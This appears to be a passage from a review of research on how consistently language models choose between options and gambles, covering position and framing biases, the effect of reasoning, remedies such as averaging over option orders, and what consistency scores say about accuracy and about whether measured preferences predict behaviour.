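A model that answers with a letter may also favour particular letters. Didenko and colleagues report that Zheng and colleagues (2024) gave two models a balanced set of 1,000 questions. LLaMA-30B chose A 35% of the time and D 16%, while GPT-3.5 chose C most often, at 32%. Zheng and colleagues attributed this bias more to the letters than to the options' positions, because it fell sharply when the letters were removed.

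But removing the letters also changes the task, because the experimenter must instead compare the probabilities the model assigns to the full text of each option. Accuracy fell by 2.1 percentage points on one test and 7.0 on another. For one model, Falcon-7B, removing the letters reduced the measure of bias from 28.7 to 13.7, so about half of it remained. Evidence from newer models, such as Buchanan and Foster's test with random labels, points more towards position than letters as the source of the bias.

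*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) gives an example in which position narrowly outweighs content. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, was asked whether a radiator gives off heat, light, solar or electrical energy. It answered A in all four rotations of the list, so it was right only when heat came first.

| Option listed as A | Probability of that option | Probability of heat |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical | 56% | 44% |
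| Solar | 56% | 44% |
| Light | 68% | 32% |

The other two wrong options received almost no probability in any of these rotations. The model clearly favoured heat over any wrong option that was not listed first, but not quite strongly enough to overcome the advantage an option gained from being listed as A.

### Training in mathematical reasoning

Ge and colleagues compared open models from the same families, some trained to answer directly and others trained for mathematics or long reasoning. They fitted the choice model described earlier, in which a high β means that even a small difference in value decides the choice.

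| Model | β with stated odds (gains / losses) | β with histories (gains / losses) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 57 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 2.45 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 1,000 / 403 | 7 / 0.82 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | 56 / 0.01 | 17 / 2.84 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 726 / 1,000 | 668 / 585 |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct | 215 / 121 | 4.80 / 1.29 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 466 |

When the odds were stated, the mathematics or thinking version had a much higher β in every pair. The estimates are rough, and a low β can come from choosing by position, but the differences are large and all in the same direction. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training apparently helped it compare expected values when it was given the odds, but not when it had to estimate them from 20 or 100 past payoffs.

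The developers of the Olmo models published snapshots from several stages of training, so the stages can be compared. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers. It then learns from pairs of better and worse replies, and finally from rewards for its own answers. After supervised fine-tuning, the 7B thinking model already had a β of 1,000 for gains, compared with 309 for the direct-answer model. Ge and colleagues therefore suggest that supervised fine-tuning is the main source of the difference.

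In their results with histories, however, the thinking model's β for gains was only 21.7 after supervised fine-tuning but 1,000 at the end of training, so the later stages may matter more when a problem requires estimation.

The direct-answer model also started from the thinking model's fine-tuned snapshot. Its β for gains fell from 1,000 to 309 after it learned to give direct answers. It may have lost some skill at comparing gambles, or it may only have stopped writing out the calculation. Researchers could find out which by asking it to reason at length before choosing.

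### Do newer models just calculate expected value?

Recent OpenAI models are both steadier and more risk-neutral than older ones. Mikaelson and colleagues suggest this is because the newer models increasingly calculate each option's expected value and choose the option with the higher one. If so, these models could be steady without having a firm attitude to risk.

Their evidence comes partly from conditions that make expected value easier to calculate. Older models were closer to risk-neutral when they saw all eleven choices together rather than separately, and when the prompt asked for reasoning rather than a bare answer. The newest models were close to risk-neutral in every condition, as one would expect if they calculated expected value even without help.

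This evidence doesn't rule out that larger models or better training made answers steadier and, separately, more risk-neutral. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that either could have contributed. Claude Opus 5 is also recent, but it is more cautious and less steady than its rivals, so newer models don't automatically follow the trend.

Steady models also don't always maximise expected value. In another experiment, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its expected value, with equal chances. GPT-5.6 Sol was risk-neutral when the expected value was $10, but at $10 million it would accept about 8% less to avoid the gamble, taking a certain payment of about $9.2 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. Claude Sonnet 5 would give up about 24%.

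The researchers revised their explanation after comparing realistic scenarios. In some scenarios, a bad outcome triggers a stated consequence, such as a bridge closing or regulators seizing a bank. In others, it only reduces something, such as revenue or the number of trips. Models were cautious in both and about equally far from maximising expected value.

| Scenario | Shift in certainty equivalent when the prompt changed (normalised) |
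|---|---|
| Bad outcome triggers a stated consequence | 0.01–0.06 |
| Bad outcome is just a smaller amount | 0.15–0.24 |

Mikaelson and colleagues tentatively propose that a model gives steady answers when the problem leads it to a single rule. The rule need not be to maximise expected value. If only that rule made answers steady, both kinds of scenario should have been unstable. "Never let the bridge close" gives the same answer to every version of a problem, just as "take the higher expected value" does. When a prompt leaves open whether to maximise revenue or show restraint, the model has to choose between them again in every reply, and small changes can alter the choice.

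The revised explanation fits the data better, but it is based on three scenarios of each kind. Some of the shifts in the answers to the open-ended scenarios may also be reasonable, because some of the new prompts gave the model an explicit goal.

### Does more reasoning help?

The evidence is mixed on whether asking a model to reason before it answers reduces order effects. Li and colleagues found that asking for step-by-step work cut the average gap in accuracy between answer positions from 8.0 to 3.5 percentage points across their eight models. They call models with a thinking mode "nearly immune" to position bias, but they tested this on exam questions with only two DeepSeek models, one of which had little bias to begin with. Step-by-step work didn't help every model. GPT-5.2's gap was 2.2 points with five short example answers in the prompt and 8.1 points with five worked examples.

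*More Thinking, More Bias* (2026) reports that position bias grows with the length of a model's reasoning. After accounting for accuracy, the two were positively correlated in 12 of 13 tests on exam questions, with correlations between 0.11 and 0.41. The full-size DeepSeek-R1 had a bias score of 0.019 overall and 0.071 on the quarter of questions with the longest reasoning. The two studies are compatible because a large reasoning model can have very little position bias on average and still have more on the questions that are hard for it.

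Long reasoning may result from those hard questions rather than cause the bias. *The First Impression Problem* (Dang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that models reason for longer when their reasoning conflicts with an early guess. *Value Leakage* (2026), which examines how models' own values affect their answers, found the opposite correlation in most models, with less bias in longer reasoning. But those models also tended to reason for longer when their first estimate went against their preferences, so the length again partly depended on the first estimate.

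*More Thinking, More Bias* also includes an experiment that restarted a model's reasoning from different points. The later the restart, the more often the model switched to an option in its favoured position. For one 7B model, the rate rose from 16% to 32%. This is better evidence that reasoning itself adds bias, but late restart points exist only in long reasoning, so hard questions are probably overrepresented among them.

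Buchanan and Foster asked four small models to explain their reasoning before choosing between two portfolios. These choices have no correct answer, so they are closer to choices between gambles. The table converts the estimates of position bias into how often a model with no preference between the two portfolios would choose the first.

| Model | Direct answer | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 93% |
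| Ministral 3 8B | 59% | 82% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 67% | 89% |
| Qwen3 8B | 58% | 24% |

Reasoning strengthened the preference for the portfolio listed first in three models and reversed it in the fourth. It also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, so their preferences between the portfolios themselves had more influence too. The table therefore shows how position affects close choices, but not whether position decided more choices overall.

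*Does Thinking Help Fairness?* (2026) suggests a mechanism. As models reasoned about matched pairs of prompts, they became more confident in whichever answer they already leaned towards. If they leaned towards the same answer on both prompts, reasoning removed the disagreement; otherwise, it widened it. For example, a model that picks whichever option is listed first 60% of the time has an order consistency of 0.8. If reasoning raises that 60% to 95%, order consistency falls to 0.1, even though decisiveness rises from 0.6 to 0.95 and repeated runs agree more often.

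*The Long Road to the Same Answer* tested GPT-5.1 with reasoning switched on and off. The model's average bias across gain-loss framing and five other biases was 0.24 without reasoning and 0.30 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1, a difference small enough to be chance. GPT-5.1 used only about 117 tokens of reasoning per answer, however high the researchers set the limit, so the result is weak evidence about longer reasoning. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 averaged more than 1,000 tokens per answer, and their bias did not reliably fall as they used more.

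Reasoning is therefore most likely to be worth the extra computation when a problem has an answer that can be worked out. When the options are nearly tied, reasoning may only turn a slight preference into a confident choice.

### Cancelling the effect of order

With two options, a developer can keep their order from affecting the final decision by running the prompt in both orders, averaging each option's probability and choosing the option with the higher average. This doubles the computation. Averaging works better than counting votes. On the radiator question, for example, Phi-3-mini chose a different energy type in each of the four rotations, so a vote would be a four-way tie. Averaging would pick heat, which had a substantial share of the probability in every rotation.

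Longer lists are harder because the number of possible orders grows quickly. *Reducing Order Sensitivity in Decision Models* (Liu, Go and colleagues, 2026) compares eight remedies on a small model that returns probabilities for a list of options without writing out its reasoning. The table gives averages over seven sets of tasks, including exam questions, customer requests and web navigation.

| Method | Average accuracy | Right in every order tested | Processing per question |
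|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 67.9% | 57.5% | 1× |
| Correct for average position bias | 67.9% | 55.4% | 1× |
| Train on shuffled options | 68.6% | 58.8% | 1× |
| Average over 2 random orders | 68.3% | 61.3% | 2× |
| Average over 8 random orders | 68.7% | 65.2% | 8× |
| Make a shortlist, then average over its rotations | 68.5% | 68.5% | 14–32× |
| Process the options separately from the question | 60.5% | 60.5% | 1× |
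| Tree attention | 67.9% | 67.9% | 1× |

Correcting for the model's average position bias did not help. Liu and colleagues infer that the order effect differs from question to question, so one correction for all questions can't remove it. Combining a correction for favoured labels with averaging over rotations worked better. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) reports that this cut the share of answers that changed from 0.33 to between 0.14 and 0.18 in tasks with 20 options, though each question then needed 20 passes through the model.

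Rotations can also work less well than random orders. On questions with ten options, averaging over all ten rotations left a gap of 8.7 points between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every order. Averaging over eight random orders left a gap of 7.8 points. Rotation probably did worse because it leaves most options next to the same neighbours.

Tree attention addresses the cause directly by changing the model so that each option's tokens can use the question but not the other options, and every option has the same starting position. The model compares the options only at the end, so swapping them can't change the result. Training with tree attention took about 1.2 times as long per step. Adding it to a trained model without retraining lowered accuracy by 1.1 points.

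Processing the options separately from the question also removes order effects, but with a much larger loss of accuracy, because the model can't use the question to decide which details of an option matter. On questions of the form "which is not…", its accuracy was 44.4%, compared with 68.0% for the unmodified model.

Tree attention removes a model's sensitivity to order, while averaging its answers across the two orders only hides that sensitivity from the user. Developers who use averaging should therefore record how much the two answers differed.

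Neither method necessarily improves decisions much. Tree attention left average accuracy at 67.9%. The model had previously got some questions right in only some orders, but with tree attention it got the same 32.1% of questions wrong in every order. Averaging over eight orders raised accuracy by 0.8 points. In an earlier comparison that Didenko and colleagues describe, GPT-4 judged answers either six times in one order or three times in each of two orders. Using both orders raised its agreement with human judgements from 60.9% to 62.5%. The gain is small, but it suggests that, for a fixed number of runs, varying the order works better than repeating the same one.

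Liu and colleagues have only trained models of up to 4 billion parameters with tree attention. It isn't clear how well the method would work in conversational or reasoning models, because a model that writes out its reasoning could still mention one option first, and that order could affect its choice.

### Giving both probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to make advice less sensitive to whether a prompt gives the chance of success or the chance of failure. One was to state both chances in every prompt. The other was to tell the model to identify both chances and base its recommendation on them, whatever the wording. They tested both methods on 32 of their scenarios with three models.

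| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Reversed between yes and no | Rise in risk rating under loss wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 34.2% | 0.52% | 0.36 |
| Instruction to use both chances | 22.8% | 1.56% | 0.15 |
| Both chances stated | 6.7% | 0.35% | −0.01 |

Stating both chances reduced the changes to about the level of disagreement between repeated runs of one prompt, and it adds only a few words. The instruction removed only a third of the changes. Instructions have had limited success against order effects too. Zheng and colleagues found that telling models about the shuffled options did not eliminate their bias.

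An instruction may work better if it gives the model a specific step to carry out. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, models had to repeat every number in the prompt before they answered. This reduced the influence of irrelevant numbers on all five problems that tested it, though five problems are too few to rule out chance.

Stating the chances of both success and failure in the prompt doesn't change the model, so the advice could still shift if the user later mentioned only the chance of failure. The method resembles one of Tversky and Kahneman's two routes to invariance, which is to translate every version of a problem into a common form before deciding, except that here the software does the translating. This is easy for a single chance of success, because the chance of failure is whatever remains, but harder when a user loosely describes several possible outcomes, because the software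 might leave something out.

The common form may also favour one answer. If a model says "uncertain" when the prompt describes success and "no" when it describes failure, the combined prompt will make the model give one answer more reliably, but not necessarily the better one. Zhang and colleagues can't tell from their scenarios which answer is better, and they warn that a model can give stable but inappropriate advice.

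### Training for consistency

Developers can also try to reduce a model's sensitivity through training, most simply by shuffling the options each time a question comes up. Liu and colleagues found that this helped only slightly. After four rounds of training on the same questions with the options in a fixed order, the gap between average accuracy and the share of questions answered correctly in every order grew from 10.4 to 14.2 points. With shuffled options, it fell from 10.4 to 9.5. Shuffling therefore mostly offset the harm from repetition, and accuracy fell on kinds of task that were not in the training data. *Rigel-Ladon* cites another model that still changed 2.3% to 2.8% of its answers with the order after training on shuffled options.

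Other researchers target consistency more directly. Zhang and colleagues cite two examples from 2026. Hejabi and colleagues' *Flip-Flop Consistency* trains models to withstand prompt changes without using labelled answers, and Lim and colleagues' *DeFrame* is designed to reduce framing effects.

Training without labelled answers is attractive for choices that have no answer key. But agreement alone is a poor target, because a model could reach perfect agreement by always answering "uncertain". Developers would need to check separately that the model's decisions had not become worse.

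They would also need to decide which prompts should get the same answer. If the training data treated "Lose $3,500" as another wording of "$3,500", the model would learn to keep the same choice when gains become losses. It would choose an 80% chance of winning $5,000 over a certain $3,500, as a risk-neutral chooser should, but it would also choose an 80% chance of losing $5,000 over a certain loss of $3,500, which is worse on average.

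## What does a low score say about reliability?

The meaning of a low consistency score depends on whether the problem has a right answer. If it does, at least one answer is wrong whenever equivalent versions get different answers. If the answer is a matter of preference, neither answer need be wrong, but one prompt isn't enough to establish the model's preference, and whoever words the question has some control over the answer.

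### When one answer is right

Suppose a model answers two equivalent versions of 100 problems, and its answers differ on 30 of them. Two different answers can't both be right, so at least 30 of the 200 answers are wrong, and average accuracy is at most 85%. In general, if the flip rate is d,

average accuracy ≤ 1 − d/2

This limits only the average over the two versions. The model could get all 100 problems right in one version and 70 in the other, so a test that used only one version might find no errors.

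The consistency scores imply similar limits. If the probability of choosing the right option differs by g between two orders, the average probability is at most 1 − g/2. An order consistency of 0.7 means g = 0.3, so it also limits average accuracy to 85%. With three prompts the limit is 1 − g/3, because the model could always choose the right option under two of them. A prompt consistency of 0.7 therefore allows an average accuracy of up to 90%.

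A model can score high and still be wrong every time, because a chooser that always takes the option with the lower expected value is perfectly consistent. On the $5,000 problem, a model could do this by misreading an 80% chance as a 20% chance. It would value the gamble at $1,000 and refuse it, then value the loss version at −$1,000 and accept it.

Some real models probably come close to this. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on about 53,000 multiple-choice questions and five paraphrases of each, keeping the options in the same order. Four of the weakest models, including Falcon-7B and two sizes of Bloom, had identical accuracy on all six tests to the nearest percentage point, averaging 24%. Most likely, all four gave the same option number every time. A model that did this would get a perfect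 score for consistency across paraphrases and zero for consistency across option orders. Higher accuracy went with lower consistency among models with up to 15 billion parameters (a correlation of −0.51), but with higher consistency among larger models (+0.79).

In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) paraphrased factual and mathematical questions for 13 models. On school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 got 80.6% right in the original wording and 82.1% right when scored on its most common answer across all wordings. Those two answers differed on 12.7% of the problems, so the average of the two accuracies could have been as high as about 94%. It was actually 81%, because both answers were wrong on at least 12% of the problems, and comparing wordings can't reveal an error that the model repeats in all of them.

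Their headline finding, that up to 23% of questions change between correct and incorrect, needs a qualification because they also used a third label, "not attempted", for factual questions. On one set of these, GPT-3.5's label changed for 21.8% of questions, but its accuracy was only 9.1% with the original wording and 6.8% when each question was scored by its most common label. At most 15.9% of the questions can therefore have changed to or from a right answer, and the remaining changes must have been between a wrong answer and no answer.

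### Can consistency flag wrong answers?

A user without an answer key might hope that steady answers are more often right. In *Is This Your Final Answer?*, Wu, Jiang and Aragam (2026) tested this with 16 models. They measured how consistent each answer was when they repeated the prompt, paraphrased it, or put an irrelevant sentence in front of it, such as a remark about tourists before a sum about visitors to a palace. The table gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer had a higher consistency score than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

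| Task | Repetition | Paraphrase | Irrelevant sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic stories | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.92 |
| Long factual answers | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Programming | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Short factual answers | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Common sense | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| High-school statistics | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Low consistency was a useful warning sign of mistakes in arithmetic but a very weak one in statistics. On every task, paraphrasing the prompt was slightly worse at detecting mistakes than simply repeating it, so a more elaborate test isn't necessarily better.

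The evidence from agents, which carry out tasks in several steps, is similar. Mehta (2026), in *When Agents Disagree With Themselves*, gave four models search tools and 200 questions that required combining facts, and ran each question ten times. Models were right 82–87% of the time when they used at most two different sequences of steps across the ten runs, and 41–65% when they used four or more. Difficulty explains much of this gap, because easy questions tend to produce both steady behaviour and right answers. After Mehta controlled for difficulty, the link between consistency and accuracy was moderate for Gemini 3 Pro, weak for GPT-5 and Llama 3.1 70B, and absent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

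Accepting an answer only when three runs agreed raised accuracy to 87–88% for three of the four models, but left 38–46% of the questions unanswered. For Gemini 3 Pro, it raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. Repeating questions also catches a smaller share of a model's errors when the model is more consistent. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the most consistent of the four, made 61% of its errors on questions where it behaved consistently, compared with 25% for Llama.

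In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, Yagubyan (2026) examined 1,140 runs of agents that call software tools and found that 90% of results were correct when the pattern of tool calls was consistent, compared with 61% when it wasn't. But a less consistent agent isn't always less accurate. *Measuring Cross-Task Behavioral Consistency in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes two coding agents that solved similar shares of their tasks, although one was more than ten times as consistent as the other.

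These agent studies measure how behaviour varies between runs or tasks, not whether it stays the same when a problem is restated. No published study appears to test whether order, frame or prompt consistency on gambles predicts a model's later accuracy or its behaviour as an agent. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does in more agentic settings, and leave the question to future research.

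### Steering by wording

When the answer depends on preference, whoever writes the prompt can influence an inconsistent model's choice. If a model takes a gamble in 90% of runs when the gamble is listed first and 50% when it is listed second, someone selling the gamble will list it first, which raises the acceptance rate by 40 percentage points over listing it second.

Subtracting a consistency score from 1 therefore gives the average influence available to someone who can pick the most favourable version of each problem. The score falls as testers add prompts. This is a drawback when comparing studies, but it is appropriate here because a seller with thirty wordings to choose from has more influence than one with three.

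In the advice study by Zhang and colleagues, changing from gain to loss wording turned "uncertain" into "no" in about 20% of comparisons. A company could exploit this to keep its customers by describing a rival product in terms of its failure rate, without saying anything false. Users can also steer the advice by accident. Someone nervous about an operation may ask about the chance that it will fail, and the model's answer may reinforce the worry.

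A trader could exploit the same weakness repeatedly. Suppose a model will pay $1 to exchange a sure sum for a gamble under one wording, and another $1 to exchange it back under a different wording. After each round, the model has the same sure sum but has lost $2. Buchanan and Foster warn of the better-known version of this money pump, in which a chooser prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Their models almost never had such circular preferences, but position still changed some of their choices, so someone who controls the layout could exploit a model even if it ranks options sensibly under one layout.

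### How much does a flip cost?

A changed choice between two nearly equal options does little harm to the user. One way to take this into account is to multiply each change in choice probability by the difference in value between the options:

cost of restating = average of |p₁ − p₂| × |v(A) − v(B)|

Here p₁ and p₂ are the reference option's choice probabilities in the two versions, and v is the value of each option to the user. Three imaginary models show why this matters. Each one changes its choice probability by 0.6 on one of Ge and colleagues' three pairs and is perfectly steady on the other two, so all three have an order consistency of 0.8. For a risk-neutral user, the costs on the affected pair are:

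| Pair where the model changes | Difference in expected value | Cost in dollars | Cost as a share of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of $100 or 34% chance of $96 | $0.36 | $0.22 | 0.7% |
| 80% chance of $5,000 or $3,500 for certain | $500 | $300 | 7.5% |
| 10% chance of $7 or 20% chance of $4 | $0.10 | $0.06 | 7.5% |

The dollar figures are more useful if the model makes all its decisions from one budget. The percentages are more useful if each pair represents a kind of decision that might occur at any scale.

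The values should be the user's own. For the risk-averse person with $6,000 described earlier, the $5,000 gamble is worth about $3,429, so choosing it over the sure $3,500 costs them about $71. For a risk-neutral user, choosing the sure $3,500 over the gamble costs $500.

The cost of restating doesn't count mistakes that a model makes consistently. A model that always takes the sure $3,500 costs a risk-neutral user an average of $500 per choice, but its cost of restating is zero. A tester should therefore also report how far the model's choices fall short of the best option on average.

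Engineers in fields such as aviation already weight failures by severity. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents, giving rule violations of low, medium and high severity weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The paper keeps this safety score out of its overall average because rare disasters would hardly affect the average. Its measure of prompt robustness divides accuracy on reworded tasks by accuracy on the originals, so it misses changes when equal numbers of answers go from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

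In Buchanan and Foster's tests, position mostly affected choices that were close for the model. This is reassuring if the user is also nearly indifferent, but a choice that is close for the model may matter a great deal to the user. Position effects can also harm other people. If a model always picks whichever of two equally good job candidates is listed first, the employer is no worse off, but the other candidate is rejected because of the listing order.

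### Reliability and validity

Psychologists who design tests have separate names for these properties, and Mikaelson and colleagues apply the two kinds of reliability to language models.

| Term | Question | Measure for a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Test-retest reliability | Does the same prompt get the same answer again? | Same-prompt disagreement |
| Parallel-forms reliability | Do equivalent versions get the same answer? | Order consistency, prompt consistency and the rewording score |
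| Validity | Does the test measure what it is meant to measure? | Agreement with right answers or with later behaviour |

A model that chooses by tossing a fair coin has poor test-retest reliability. One that always picks the first option has perfect test-retest reliability but is unreliable across option orders, because it chooses a different option when the two swap places. Ge and colleagues' frame score measures neither kind of reliability, because flipping the sign changes the outcomes.

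In standard test theory, reliability limits validity much as the flip rate limits accuracy. A test with a reliability coefficient of 0.64 can't correlate above 0.8 (the square root of 0.64) with anything it is supposed to predict, though even a perfectly reliable test may predict nothing.

### From $10 to $10 million

Mikaelson and colleagues' results on financial stakes show that a steady answer to one problem may reveal little about the next. They used the gamble described earlier, which has an even chance of paying half or one and a half times its expected value, and varied that expected value from $10 to $10 million. Each model chose between the gamble and one of 41 sure amounts, and they ran each choice 50 times. The table shows roughly how much expected value each model would give up to avoid the gamble.

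| Model | At $10 | At $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 5% | 15% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10% | 24% |
| Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick | Under 4% | Under 4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash barely changed their answers when the researchers reworded a single gamble over tokens, but both became more cautious as the stakes rose.

Becoming more cautious as the stakes rise can be coherent. The imaginary person with $6,000, who values wealth w at −1/w, would give up less than half a cent to avoid the $10 gamble, but about $2.5 million, or 25% of its expected value, to avoid the $10 million one. Most people would probably find that reasonable, since even the worse outcome, $5 million, would make them rich.

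When a model has a low score, a single test item is not enough to predict its other choices. Mikaelson and colleagues imagine a fund manager who tries a model on a small sum before handing over the whole portfolio. If the manager wants risk-neutral choices, the trial will look fine, but the full portfolio will earn less than expected.

Changing who benefits can have a similar effect. Gemini 3.8 Flash's certainty equivalent for the token gamble was 9.50 when it played for itself and 9.10 when it played for a person. It fell to about 8.4 when the person's tokens were worth money. GPT-5.6 Sol's certainty equivalent stayed at 9.50 in all three cases, but the model became strongly risk-averse when the choice concerned a teachers' pension fund. These are different decision problems, so answering them differently does not violate description invariance.

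### Choosing one gamble and pricing the other higher

A model's answers can also conflict when the options stay the same but the question changes from "Which would you choose?" to "What is each one worth?" For example, an 80% chance of $10 and a 25% chance of $32 are both worth $8 on average. In the 1970s, the psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic found that people often choose the likelier prize in such pairs but put a higher price on the larger one.

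In a 2026 experiment, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.5 did the same. They chose between the gambles in 28 pairs and, in separate conversations, named a selling price for each gamble. Let q be the share of runs in which a model chose the safer gamble, and r the share of price comparisons in which it priced the safer gamble higher, with ties counted as half. The inconsistency rate is

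q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r

| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total inconsistency | 48.4% | 30.7% |
| Minimum that the shares allow | 34.2% | 27.1% |

Some of the total inconsistency could be due to chance. If q and r are both 0.5, the rate is 50%, even though choices and prices don't favor different gambles. The last row removes this part by using the difference between q and r, and most of the inconsistency remains. More reasoning reduced the inconsistency but didn't come close to eliminating it. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble was plainly better, so they could evidently compare gambles. They had difficulty weighing a better chance of winning against a bigger prize.

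Tests of order, frame and prompt consistency would miss a model that chooses the safer of two gambles but puts a higher price on the riskier one, because they only test choices. A trader could profit from this inconsistency without rewording anything, by selling the model the riskier gamble at its high price, letting it swap for the safer one, and buying that back at its lower price.

### Do measured preferences predict behaviour?

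For a test of a model's values, validity usually means that the test predicts what the model will do outside it. Two studies that started with very consistent preferences found mixed results on whether those preferences predicted behavior.

Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, asked five models which of 72 possible donation recipients they preferred. Rankings from pairwise choices correlated at 0.91 or higher with rankings the models gave directly. The preferences also predicted which recipients the models would recommend to a user, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98, and the models refused more often when asked about recipients they preferred less. But on complex agent tasks, the researchers found no evidence that models performed better for recipients they preferred.

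*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) found the same gap in seven other models. A ranking fitted to each model's choices correctly predicted 94% of further choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for an imaginary competition, where a winning entry would bring about an outcome the model had ranked high or low. Judges who couldn't see the outcome preferred the work done for the high-ranked one 51.2% of the time (95% confidence interval 48.7% to 53.6%). When the prompt simply urged the model to do its best, they preferred that work 76.8% of the time, so the judges could recognize better work.

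Behaviour in a similar setting may be a better guide to how a model will act than a questionnaire. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) had models play three games in which a player's gain can conflict with the good of others and the environment. Preferences measured by standard economic tests didn't consistently predict how the models played, but a description of their behaviour fitted to one game predicted their play in the other two with some success.

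Even that kind of transfer may be limited for risk-taking. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) changed the internal activity of four small models while they answered questionnaires and played two games of chance. Changes derived from descriptions of risk-taking people or personalities altered the models' self-descriptions in 31 of 40 tests, but altered their play in none of 40. Changes derived from a model's own choices in one game strongly affected its play in that game, but kept only 7% of their effect in the other. These experiments did not directly test whether a model that is cautious in one game is also cautious in the other, but the effects of the internal changes suggest that a single "attitude to risk" may be the wrong thing to look for.

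### Advice, judges and tests of values

Developers of advice systems should test whether a recommendation changes when the same facts are reworded, especially by someone with an interest in the answer. If it changes, the system can tell the user that the decision is close or that the facts don't settle it, which is more honest than presenting one answer as firm advice. A consistent recommendation may still be wrong. When a decision depends on how much risk the user wants to take, the system also needs that information, because even a perfectly consistent model may be applying someone else's preferences.

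For model judges, the accuracy limit applies whenever one text is better than the other. GPT-4o mini's reversal rate of 28% in one of the layouts described earlier would then limit its average accuracy to 86%. If the texts are equally good, its reversals aren't errors, but a company could still make its own model look better by always listing that model's text first. A judge that never reverses may still be unreliable, because it may prefer the longer text every time. Zhou and Ackerman's comparison of ordinary work with work done under encouragement is a useful example to follow, because it tests whether judges respond to a difference in quality that ought to exist.

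Researchers who measure values or risk attitudes should treat a high consistency score as a reason to test further, not as a finding about those attitudes. Before calling a model risk-neutral, they would need to vary the stakes, the beneficiary and the type of question, then compare the answers with the model's choices in the kind of task it will perform. If they have tested only a $10 gamble, they should limit their conclusions to gambles of that size.
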